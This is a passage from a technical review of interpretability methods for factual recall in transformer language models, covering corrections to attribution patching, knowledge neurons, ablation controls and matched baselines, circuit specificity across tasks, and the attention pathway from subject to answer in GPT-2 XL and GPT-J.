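
R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇M · δ|

A small R means that curvature hardly changes the estimate. In the sigmoid example, R is 0.545 / 0.141 = 3.9, a clear warning. For Pythia-410M, flagging components with R above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong. R is therefore most useful for deciding where to use more computation. On prompts about Mary and John in GPT-2 small, correcting only the heads flagged at a stricter threshold of 0.1 achieved 97% of the full improvement with 28% of the computation.

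For a large patch, even the second-order estimate can be very inaccurate. On the Mary and John prompts in Pythia-410M, it raised the error for the most important heads from 22% to 47%. To correct this, Zhang and Wang divide the patch into smaller steps and recompute the gradient and curvature at each one. Five steps reduced that error to 18%. In the sigmoid example, four steps give an estimate of −0.99.

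The tests covered seven models from five families: GPT-2 small, Pythia (410 million and 2.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2 (2 and 9 billion) and Llama-3.1-8B. Across all attention heads, one correction typically removed 72–90% of the error in attribution patching. It removed 56–67% for MLP neurons measured before their activation function, but only 2–7% for neurons measured after it, where the estimates were already good. A head in GPT-2 small that detects repeated names ranked 7th of 144 by exact patching, 27th by attribution patching and 12th after the correction.

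The gains were much smaller for factual recall. The table below covers the five heads with the largest true effects and gives the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model, prompts | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Mary and John | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mary and John | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 |
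| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

Attribution patching also ranks heads less accurately on factual prompts. Its top five heads contained on average 31% of the true top five in Pythia-410M, 46% in Llama-3.1-8B and 47% in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 78–88% on the Mary and John prompts. Averaging the scores over many prompts before ranking seems to help, since the resulting order of all heads in Gemma-2-2B agreed fairly well with activation patching (a rank correlation of 0.72). Attribution is therefore more reliable for finding heads that matter across many facts than for explaining how the model recalled a single fact.

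It is unclear why the errors on facts persist. Integrating the gradient head by head should converge on the exact effect, yet ten steps still left an error of 41% in Gemma-2-2B and 64% in Pythia-410M. Ten steps may be too few, or the estimates may differ from exact patching for reasons other than curvature. The corruption was also an odd choice for studying recall, because it replaced the token at position 3 with a random one, whether or not that token belonged to the subject. In a separate test with swapped landmarks, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, the correction reduced the average error by 54% in GPT-2 small and 59% in Pythia-410M, though that average includes the many heads that hardly affect the answer.

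Exact patches on a small sample can also correct the remaining estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that a component's error tends to recur across prompts for the same task, so its average error on some prompts can be subtracted from its estimates on others. For attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, this correction cut the error in estimated average effects on factual prompts by 75–79%. However, it increased the error by 52% on the Mary and John prompts in Qwen2.5-7B, and smaller errors did not reliably improve the list of the ten most important heads.

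### Direct contributions and patching effects in reward models

Direct attribution and patching can rank components very differently. The clearest comparison comes from reward models, which score a text's quality with a single number that developers use to train chat models. Nadaf studied two, Skywork and ArmoRM, both built on 8-billion-parameter Llama models. A reward model multiplies its final vector by one weight vector instead of an unembedding matrix, so each layer's direct contribution to the score is easy to compute.

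For each comparison, Nadaf took a preferred and a dispreferred answer, replaced one layer's activations in the preferred run with those from the other run, and recorded the change in score. Repeating this for all 64 attention and MLP layers gave a ranking to set beside the direct contributions. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and −1 opposite ones:

| Quality tested | Skywork | ArmoRM |
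|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |

Each number comes from a single pair of answers, so the results could differ on other pairs. The results also concern preferences rather than recall, and direct contributions rather than gradient-based estimates. They agree with McGrath and colleagues' finding that, for factual prompts, direct contributions and patching effects matched well only in late layers.

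On the helpfulness pair in Skywork, the last three MLP layers had the largest direct contributions (5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 points), while the first two MLP layers had the largest patching effects (30.3 and 11.5). This difference follows partly from the definitions. Late layers have few layers after them, so they affect the output mostly directly. Early layers mostly produce information that later layers process. Little of this information contributes directly to the output, but replacing it changes the input to every later layer.

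The average score gap between preferred and dispreferred answers for helpfulness was 6.4 points, so the 30.3-point change from patching probably reflects more than the other answer's information. Combining the first layer of one text with the rest of another may simply disrupt the model.

Late MLP layers had almost no patching effect, which Nadaf explains by redundancy, with parallel paths compensating when one layer changes. This cannot be the whole explanation for the last MLP layer, because no later layer can compensate for it. It may add a similar amount to both answers' scores, like the head that raises the scores of all city names, in which case its contribution would be large but swapping it would change little.

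### Knowledge neurons

One of the best-known claims about factual recall began with an attribution score. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), Dai and colleagues searched for individual MLP neurons that hold facts in BERT, an earlier kind of language model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides. For a neuron with activation w, the score is:

score = w × ∫₀¹ P′(γw) dγ

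P is the probability of the right answer as a function of that neuron's activation, P′ is the slope of P, and γ scales the activation from zero to its normal value. Since only one neuron changes, the integral is evaluated as in the sigmoid example. With enough steps, the score equals the probability lost by setting that neuron alone to zero.

According to *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), Dai and colleagues traced each relational fact to between two and five neurons, mostly in the top layers, and found that setting these to zero lowered the probability of the right answer but left other tokens largely unaffected. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) reports that stronger activation went with stronger expression of the fact, and uses the neurons' activity as an indicator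 of whether a model recalls a fact while reasoning.

The number of neurons is small partly because of how the search works. Niu and colleagues kept the neurons that reached 20% of the highest score on a large enough share of the prompts, and they raised or lowered the required share until two to five neurons remained. The search would therefore return only a few neurons even if a fact were spread over hundreds.

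Niu and colleagues then applied the search to grammar. In BERT, it found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plurals "these" and "those". Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely and most singular ones more likely, including words not used in the search. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which isn't plural but usually comes before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons track which words occur together and don't store knowledge.

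They also found that suppressing the neurons flipped at most 5.2% of the model's choices on grammar. For facts, they cite earlier tests in which editing the neurons produced the intended new answer between 1.66% (GPT-J on CounterFact) and 47.86% of the time.

These results weaken the claim that a few neurons *contain* a fact, but they don't show that the neurons are irrelevant to recall. A component can contribute to an answer even if changing that component isn't enough to change the answer. The same search also finds neurons associated with grammar, so it isn't specific to facts, but this doesn't establish what any particular neuron does.

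*Darkness Visible* (2026) added to the doubts by repeating the search on 20 factual prompts, in a 3,072-neuron layer of a model other than BERT. Eight neurons appeared in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, although the answers ranged from "Paris" to "Jupiter". This is hard to reconcile with each neuron storing a particular fact. Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero *raised* the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. The paper's explanation is that these neurons push the output towards function words such as "the", so the right answer becomes more likely without them. The paper does not establish whether the same is true of BERT.

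That increase also shows the limits of scoring neurons separately. A positive score means that zeroing the neuron should lower the probability, so if the 20 neurons had positive scores, they must have interacted when zeroed together. Redundancy is another such interaction. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) describes evidence that several neurons can encode the same fact, in which case each may score low because the model can still recall the fact using the others. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) describes the opposite problem, that a single neuron has to serve several unrelated facts because models often store more facts than they have neurons. It proposes analyzing features instead of neurons, where features are directions in the activations that other methods extract.

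### Recall components during the training of OLMo-7B

Attribution scores take less compute than patching, which makes some otherwise impractical studies possible. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed factual recall through the training of OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers and 1,024 attention heads. They used 160 facts from ten relations, such as a country's capital or a film's director, and examined 40 snapshots from the first 838 billion tokens of training as well as the finished model.

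The information flow routes method starts at the predicted token and works backwards through the network, keeping the connections whose contribution exceeds a threshold at each step. It does not alter the model. Hakimi and colleagues then sorted components by where they appeared in these routes. General components contribute across the whole sentence, while entity components contribute mainly at the subject and answer. More specialised components contribute only when the model produces the answers for one relation or one fact.

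The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 during training, or from 11% to 41% of all heads. Heads specific to a relation's answers increased from 8 to 78 in number, and those specific to single facts from 11 to 99. General heads tended to keep their roles, while fact-specific heads changed constantly. MLP layers looked more stable, and most remained general. Hakimi and colleagues warn that this may be an artefact, because they used a much higher threshold for MLP layers and because each layer groups thousands of neurons together.

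All of these claims about roles rest on attribution alone. A head counts as "deactivated" if it contributes less than the threshold, whether or not the model can do without it, and no experiment removed the fact-specific heads to see whether the model lost those facts. Hakimi and colleagues say that activation patching and causal tracing would have taken too much compute to run on 40 snapshots. They also see an advantage in avoiding the complications of self-repair, but their method avoids these by not intervening on the model, so it cannot show which heads the model depends on.

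Only about 20% of the fact-specific heads matched between the last snapshot and the finished model. This turnover is also less surprising given that the finished model had trained on 2.7 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as the snapshot. In addition, for a fact with a one-token answer, a head's score is either 0 or 1, so a slight change near the threshold could add or remove the head.

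The study's claims about accuracy are better supported because they are based on the model's answers. OLMo-7B first ranked the right answer highest for 80% of the location facts after training on about 104 billion tokens, and reached the same level for people's names after about 293 billion. The routes suggest which components changed in between, but only interventions on those snapshots could show whether these changes improved the model's recall.

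## Removing components with proper controls

Ablation tests whether a model still recalls facts without the components that attribution scored highest. Almost any ablation does some damage, so a drop in the right answer's probability is hard to interpret on its own. The drop is evidence about recall if it is larger than the drop from removing similar components, and if performance on other tasks falls less.

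### Separate facts for selection and testing

Suppose a researcher ablates each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small on 100 facts and picks the five with the largest effects. Some of these heads ranked that high partly by chance, because they happened to matter for a few of those facts. Measuring the five on the same facts would overstate their effects, so the researcher has to measure them again on facts that weren't used to pick them.

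When factual prompts are split, rewordings of the same fact belong on the same side, since otherwise the test facts are not new. Different facts can also share an answer, as many in CounterFact do, so a head that simply favours "Paris" could look useful on both sides. Keeping facts with the same answer on one side would expose such a head.

*ObserverBench* (2026), a benchmark for interpretability methods, selects heads and tests them on different prompts. It first ranks a model's 784 heads by how strongly they attend to a target value among distractors. It then ablates each of the top 32 individually on one set of prompts and uses a fixed rule to choose eight. On 256 new prompts, removing these eight heads does much more harm than removing matched heads.

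A separate test set is no longer a safeguard if the researcher uses it repeatedly. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, fixed the method, the intervention site and the decision rule in advance, then analysed each test set once. Trying other methods on the same test set after one fails amounts to a search, so the eventual success of one method is not evidence.

### What to put in the component's place

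There are three common replacements: zero, the component's average output over a set of prompts, and its output on another prompt (resample ablation). *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) compares the first two by splitting a head's output on prompt x into two parts:

output(x) = average output + deviation(x)

Only the deviation depends on the prompt. The replacements remove different parts, and each can introduce a problem of its own:

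| Replacement | What it removes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | average and deviation | the model may never have seen a zero output in training |
| Average | deviation | the average may not resemble any real output |
| Output on another prompt | deviation | it brings in the other prompt's information |

Zero ablation assumes that zero is a neutral value, which it often isn't. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) repeats an example from Neel Nanda, in which a head adds 100 to the residual stream whatever the input. Later layers have come to depend on the 100, so setting the head's output to zero could badly damage the model, even though that output carries no information about the prompt. Replacing the output with its average would change nothing, because the average is also 100.

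The prompts used to compute a head's average output partly determine what the ablation tests. If they all ask which city a landmark is in, the average still carries the information that a city should come next. Replacing the head's output with this average then removes only what the head contributes to choosing *which* city. Using an average over many kinds of facts would also remove some of the information that a city should come next.

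Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, demonstrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so they knew its algorithm. The model computes what fraction of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero removes position information the model needs, but replacing its value with the one from another input has no effect, because the positions are identical. Whether the connection is necessary therefore depends on whether keeping track of positions counts as part of the task.

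Resampling keeps each activation realistic, but it can count an effect twice. Suppose a head adds 1.5 to the logit of "Seattle" on the Space Needle prompt and 1.5 to the logit of "Paris" on the Eiffel Tower prompt. Setting the head's output to zero on the Space Needle prompt lowers the logit difference between "Seattle" and "Paris" by 1.5. Replacing it with the output from the Eiffel Tower prompt lowers the difference by 3, because this removes 1.5 from the logit of "Seattle" and also adds 1.5 to the logit of "Paris". Drawing replacements from many prompts spreads that increase over many wrong answers.

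The choice of replacement can also change which components look important. Li and Janson ranked the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on prompts about Mary and John. For the reference ranking, they replaced each component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names, which preserves most of the context. The ranking from zero ablation had a correlation of 0.59 with this reference. The correlation was 0.83 for replacement with either averages or outputs from random prompts, and 0.91 for optimal ablation, which uses the least harmful constant.

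Replacing a component's output with zeros sometimes has a similar effect to replacing it with its average. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five selected heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages. Comparing the two methods is a useful check that takes little compute. If the results differ, the component's average output probably matters, or the zeros are disrupting the model in some other way.

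### Removing one head and nothing else

An ablation can also go wrong in the code. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) audited a program meant to zero one head of GPT-2 small. The model joins the outputs of a layer's 12 heads into one vector, multiplies it by an output matrix, and adds the product to the residual stream. To remove a head, the program has to zero that head's slice of the vector before the multiplication. The audited program zeroed a slice of the same width after the multiplication, when the matrix had already mixed the heads' outputs.

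For example, a layer might have two heads that produce the single numbers 3 and 1. The output matrix turns the first into 3 × (1, 1) = (3, 3) and the second into 1 × (2, −1) = (2, −1), so the layer outputs their sum, (5, 2). Removing the first head correctly leaves (2, −1). Zeroing the first entry of the sum instead gives (0, 2), which removes only part of each head's contribution.

Huang ran both versions on all 144 heads. The effects they measured were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again did not overlap. The faulty program also produces a plausible ranking of heads, so its output doesn't reveal the mistake. Huang's corrected code therefore includes automatic tests that check that the intervention zeroes exactly the requested slice, leaves every other value unchanged,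 and has no effect once it is switched off.

Huang's experiments tested copying, not factual recall. The model saw four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to supply the fourth, so the answer was in the prompt. The same programming error would also invalidate a study of recall, but the heads that Huang found are not evidence about how models recall facts.

### Floors and ceilings

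GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right. Removing a head could make the model much less confident without changing its top answer, so accuracy would barely change. Huang also tested the model on adding two numbers, where it scored 0.0%, so removing a head could not lower accuracy.

Recall experiments are prone to the ceiling problem. If the experimenter keeps only facts that the model answers correctly, accuracy starts at 100% and falls only when the model ranks another answer above the correct one. If the model already fails the comparison task, its accuracy is at the floor and an ablation can't lower it, so the removed heads will look specific to recall even if they aren't.

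A continuous measure can detect effects that accuracy misses. Huang used the log-probability of the right answer, and Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference for patching. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) gives an example from OLMo 1B, which completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Replacing five selected heads with their averages lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, but the logit advantage of valid years over invalid ones fell by 1.98, from about 5.0.

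Averages over prompts can also hide large differences between them. Miller and colleagues tested a published circuit for the Mary and John prompts by ablating everything outside it. On average, the circuit reproduced most of the model's preference for the right name, but on many individual prompts it recovered far too little or far too much. Reporting the spread across facts as well as the mean would show whether a component matters for most facts or only a few.

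### Matched controls

With the corrected code, Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying examples and measured them on 100 others. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts the probability by about a third. For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads from the whole model, and another 1,000 that excluded the selected heads but had the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set.

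The random sets had an average effect of 0.029 and the layer-matched sets 0.051, and no set of either kind reached 0.412. With k as the number of control sets that do at least as well as the selected one, and B as the total number, the p-value is:

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

Here the p-value is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains that adding 1 to both the numerator and the denominator keeps the false positive rate at its nominal level. The formula also means that 20 control sets cannot give a p-value below 1/21, or about 0.048, however large the effect is.

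Some studies compare their heads with a single random set, which is close to useless. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, studied heads that attend to images in models that take both images and text. They forced sets of 100 heads to attend to the right or the wrong part of an image and scored how far the answer followed. Different random sets from the same layers scored anywhere from −0.34 to +0.84, so a single draw could make the selected heads look either excellent or worthless. None of the 12 selected sets stood out against the full distribution of random sets. When Kadir and Sonntag instead blocked the heads from attending to the image, two of the selected sets did more harm than all 250 of their controls.

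Huang scored both the selected five heads and each control set by averaging effects already measured one head at a time. Huang never removed five heads together, so the experiment cannot detect heads that substitute for each other or work only in combination.

Matching by layer matters because removing heads does more damage in some layers than in others, but it is a poor control in layers that the whole model relies on. Xu removed five heads from the first layer of OLMo 1B, chosen for their behaviour on sequences such as the days of the week, and accuracy fell by 80.5 points. Removing five other heads from that layer lowered it by 57.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 18.1. The selected heads did more harm, but removing almost any five heads there would have caused most of the drop. In Pythia 1B, the heads selected for the task about years were spread over five later layers.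 Removing them lowered accuracy by 69 points, while removing random heads from the same layers did not lower it.

Controls should match the selected heads in output size as well as layer and number. Removing a head with a large output may do more damage than removing one with a small output, whatever the heads compute. In *ObserverBench*, each control head comes from the same layer as the selected head, shares some of its inputs, and has an output of similar size. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tests a group of copying heads in a 160-million-parameter model against 200 control sets matched on observable features like these. The selected group ranked at the 99th percentile (p = 0.015), so a few of the controls did at least as well. This is still better evidence than beating every random set, because the matched controls were harder to beat.

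A group's total effect can also hide opposing contributions. Xu tested Pythia 1B on prompts that place two people in two cities and then ask where one of them lives. Removing five heads that attended to the right city *raised* accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%, and removing any one of them also raised it. In OLMo 1B, three of the five heads selected the same way supported the right answer, one worked against it and one had no effect. Ablating heads individually as well as together reveals these opposing effects.

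### Harm to other tasks

Beating matched controls shows that the selected heads matter more than others for the task. They might still matter just as much for everything else. Huang tested this by subtracting the heads' effect on addition from their effect on copying, and comparing the result with the same difference for random sets:

| Run | Difference for selected heads | p-value |
|---|---|---|
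| GPT-2 small, 200 examples per task | 0.139 | 0.078 |
| GPT-2 small, 500 examples per task | 0.056 | 0.274 |
| DistilGPT2, 200 examples per task | 0.492 | 0.001 |

Huang committed in advance to doing the larger run and reporting its result whatever the outcome. The effect shrank, whereas a real effect should strengthen with more data. The claim that the heads are specific to copying therefore failed in GPT-2 small, though it passed in DistilGPT2.

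Addition is a poor comparison because GPT-2 small cannot add. A change in the log-probability of the right sum therefore need not reflect a loss of ability. A study of recall would do better to compare facts with tasks that the model performs well and that use similar prompts. For example, it could remove the components selected for the locations of landmarks, then test how well the model recalls athletes' sports, follows ordinary grammar and copies names from the prompt.

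### Circuits for six tasks

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani tested specificity more broadly. Their tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, Mary and John prompts, questions about the colours of objects described in the prompt, and the Easy and Challenge parts of ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The main experiments covered five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3 4B.

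Each task's circuit consisted of the heads and MLP layers that EAP-IG or RelP scored in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 examples. The same procedure was repeated with individual MLP neurons. All accuracy measurements came from 200 separate examples.

Their measure of consistency, called reuse, is the average share of an example's own circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. It is high if the model relies on much the same components whichever sum or sentence it gets. For necessity, they built a control into the formula:

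necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / intact accuracy

The control is a random set of components from outside the circuit, matched to it in size and in its mix of heads and MLP layers. Suppose a model scores 80% intact, 20% without the circuit and 60% without the control set. The circuit's necessity is then (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.50. The formula from Barez and colleagues has no control and would give 0.75, because it also counts the damage that removing any set of that size would do.

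The specificity gap compares circuits across tasks:

specificity gap = drop on a task without its own circuit − average drop on that task without another task's circuit

A gap near zero means that the circuits are interchangeable as far as damage is concerned. The table gives the median reuse and the average of the other measures. Necessity and the first gap come from zero ablation:

| Units | Attribution method | Reuse | Necessity | Gap, zeros (points) | Gap, averages (points) |
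|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Whole attention heads and MLP layers recur across examples of a task, but removing another task's circuit harms performance almost as much as removing the task's own. For neurons, removing the task's own circuit does far more harm than removing another task's, but few of a task's neurons recur across examples. A set of neurons can therefore be specific to a task without describing how the model handles most instances of it. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani also tried features extracted by sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as combinations of many directions. The feature circuits were about a tenth of the size of the neuron circuits, with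 nearly the same specificity and only slightly higher reuse.

Whole components have low specificity partly because the circuits are large. Llama 3.2 3B has 672 heads and 28 MLP layers, and under EAP-IG the average circuit for an addition problem contained 42 heads and every MLP layer. A model is unlikely to do anything well without its MLP layers. The control set for that circuit also cannot include any MLP layers, so the circuit's necessity score partly reflects the difference between removing MLP layers and removing heads. When the circuit for addition was limited to the top 1% of components, it was specific in most of the models.

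Smaller sets of heads can be much more selective. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports that removing the five heads Llama-3.1-8B needed for GSM8K lowered arithmetic performance by 60.2%, but lowered the paper's measure of general performance by only 1.0%. Removing five random heads lowered GSM8K performance by about 6%. Low specificity is therefore a property of these large circuits, not of attention heads in general.

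The choice of attribution method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of components found in both by the number found in either, so identical circuits score 1 and circuits with nothing in common score 0. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task scored 0.23, or 0.16 for neurons, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks scored 0.56. Because two reasonable methods found mostly different circuits for the same task, it is hard to call either one the model's circuit for that task.

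On the Mary and John type of prompt, removing the 256 sparse features that recurred across examples left Gemma 2 2B's accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's highest-scoring features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from example to example. If factual recall works the same way, a circuit made of components that recur across facts could include those that represent "is in the city of" but miss those that supply "Seattle".

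The study does not test this, because none of its tasks measures factual recall directly. ARC requires knowledge, but the prompt includes the right answer among the options. The corrupted prompts keep the same question and only reorder the options, so that a different letter becomes correct. Components that supply the scientific knowledge may behave almost identically on both versions and so receive low scores. The resulting circuits probably match an answer to its letter more than they recall the answer.

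### From correlation to a causal role

Huang arranges claims about a component in five levels. The evidence that each one needs follows from the tests above:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Its activity correlates with recall | activations or attribution scores that vary with the model's answers |
| Its activations contain the answer | a probe that works on held-out facts and beats one trained on shuffled labels |
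| Removing it affects recall | a verified ablation that does more harm on held-out facts than matched controls |
| It contributes specifically to recall | a difference between harm to recall and harm to other tasks that exceeds the difference for matched controls |
| It has a particular role in recall | interventions with results that a description of the role predicts |

Huang places the GPT-2 small heads at the third level, because they beat both kinds of control but failed the test of specificity. Researchers can skip levels. Huang never trained a probe, and showing that removal affects the output does not require one. The roles that Hakimi and colleagues assigned to heads in OLMo-7B, though detailed, are still at the first level.

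One of Eftekharizadeh's experiments shows why moving from the second level to the third is hard. Language models answered questions after reading that an expert favoured a particular wrong option, and then explained their answers. In one model, a direction in the activations encoded which option the expert had named (R² = 0.95). Changing the activations along this direction shifted the explanation more than changing them along a random direction with similar geometry, which would usually be accepted as proof that the model used the information. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61–76% of the effect, so most of the effect was unrelated to the option the expert had named.

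The fifth level requires a description specific enough to test. Barez and colleagues present causal abstraction as a formal version of this requirement, in which changing a part of the description must have the same consequences as changing the corresponding part of the model. For example, if a head copies the city from the last subject token to the end of the prompt, then replacing the Space Needle's vector at that token with the Eiffel Tower's should make the head promote "Paris", and preventing the head from attending to that token should remove its contribution. A drop in accuracy after ablation is not enough to establish this role, because ablating a head with any of many other roles could also lower accuracy.

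Even strong evidence from ablation leaves some claims open, because an average effect over a set of prompts does not show what would have happened on a particular one (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*). For example, a head can pass every test in the table for landmarks in general but play no part in recalling facts about the Space Needle.

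A failed test is also inconclusive. Eftekharizadeh allows only the verdict "not established", because the model may use the information through a component or direction that the experiment didn't alter. A small drop after ablation doesn't show that the component was inactive in the intact model either, since later layers can compensate.

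## The recall pathway in GPT-style models and how it withstands damage

How much later layers can compensate for a lost component depends on what the component did and what comes after it, so it helps to know the route from the subject to the answer. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, describe this route in three steps. Early MLP layers add many attributes of the subject to the vector at the last subject token. Information about the relation then reaches the last token of the prompt. Attention heads in the upper layers then extract the requested attribute from the subject's vector. They tested this account in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J using, for each model, about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly.

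### Blocking attention between tokens

Information moves between tokens only through attention, so an experimenter can cut a route by stopping one token from attending to another. Geva and colleagues call this attention knockout. Each head computes a raw score for every earlier token, and softmax turns these scores into attention weights. Setting the score for a blocked token to minus infinity makes its weight zero. (The remaining weights still add up to 1, so the head attends more to the other tokens.)

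One experiment blocked the last token of the prompt from attending to the subject's tokens in nine consecutive layers of GPT-2 XL, or five of GPT-J, and repeated this at every depth. In the middle-to-upper layers, this lowered the answer's probability by up to 60% of its original value. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, and did so in earlier layers. The relation therefore seems to reach the last token before the subject's information does.

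The subject's last token matters more than its other tokens. When the prompt's final token could attend to only one subject token, the prediction usually stayed the same if that token was the subject's last. If it was any other subject token, the prediction's probability typically fell by 50–100%.

These effects are large partly because blocking attention to the first token of a prompt does substantial damage in GPT-style models, whatever the token is, and in many prompts that token belongs to the subject. When Geva and colleagues left the first token visible, blocking the subject lowered the probability by up to 40% instead of 60%. In GPT-J, the effect of blocking the relation in layers 5–20 shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. The peaks for the relation and the subject stayed in the same order, so the evidence for that order is stronger than the evidence for the exact percentages.

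Geva and colleagues also warn that information can leak past the blocked layers. If they block attention in layers 20 to 28, the last token may already have received what it needs in layer 15. Blocking a range of layers reduces leakage but does not remove it. Leakage makes a route look less important than it is, so a small drop after blocking is inconclusive, though a large one still shows that the route matters. In GPT-2 XL, for example, blocking attention to the relation had almost no effect in any single layer but a larger effect across several layers.

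### Enriching the subject and extracting the answer

To see what the subject's vector contains, Geva and colleagues multiplied it by the unembedding matrix at each layer and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, these included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". They then measured the attributes rate, which is the share of the 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after removing common words. The rate rose to nearly 50% at the last subject token. For the average of the subject's input embeddings, it was 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J.

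They next set the MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero in ten consecutive layers. In GPT-2 XL, doing this in the early layers lowered the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. This result gives early MLP layers a larger role than did Meng and colleagues' tracing, which pointed to the middle layers. However, this experiment measured the attributes rate rather than the probability of the answer. Zeroing the MLP outputs in ten early layers may also damage much more than the subject's attributes, since the first MLP layer of GPT-2 affects the output on any task.

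To test the last step, they looked at what each attention layer adds to the last token of the prompt. If the layer's output gives its highest score to the token that the model eventually predicts, they count an extraction. The table shows the share of prompts with an extraction in at least one attention layer:

| Tokens visible to the last token | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| All | 68.2% | 76.7% |
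| All except the subject's | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Only the subject's | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Only itself and the last subject token | 44.4% | 34.8% |

MLP layers at the last token produced an extraction much less often, for 31.3% of prompts in GPT-2 XL and 41.0% in GPT-J. If the last subject token and the last prompt token held all the information needed, the bottom row would match the top row. The bottom row is much lower, especially in GPT-J, though hiding the first token probably explains some of the gap.

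Attention makes the answer stand out more than it did in the subject's vector. In GPT-2 XL, when an extraction occurred, the right token ranked about 1,000th on average in that vector but first in the attention output. Enrichment also contributes to extraction, since the extraction rate fell by up to 50% when Geva and colleagues gave the attention layers a subject vector from an earlier layer.

Attention heads may store some of the knowledge. For 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of at least one head mapped one of the subject's tokens to the answer, such as "iPod" to "Apple". This test only approximates what the heads do, because it applies their weights to plain token embeddings rather than the enriched vectors they receive. The result still complicates the hypothesis that MLP layers store facts and attention only moves them.

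### Several contributions to one answer

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) found in *Summing Up The Facts* that many heads contribute to several answers at once, and that the model produces the right answer because more of these heads contribute to it than to the others. This involves less selection than the three-step account suggests, where the relation works like a query that selects one attribute of the subject.

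For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads promote things associated with the Colosseum, while others promote countries in general. Suppose they add the following amounts to three logits:

| Source | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that use the subject | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Heads that use the relation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 |

If these were the only possible answers, either group alone would give "Italy" a probability of 47%. Together they give it 79%.

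Chughtai and colleagues studied 106 prompts covering ten relations, mainly in Pythia-2.8B. A head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so they could split its direct logit attribution into contributions from the subject's tokens and from the relation's tokens. For a given relation, they call a head a subject head if its average contribution from the subject's tokens is more than ten times that from the relation's, a relation head if the reverse is true, and a mixed head if it falls in between. They acknowledge that these cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary.

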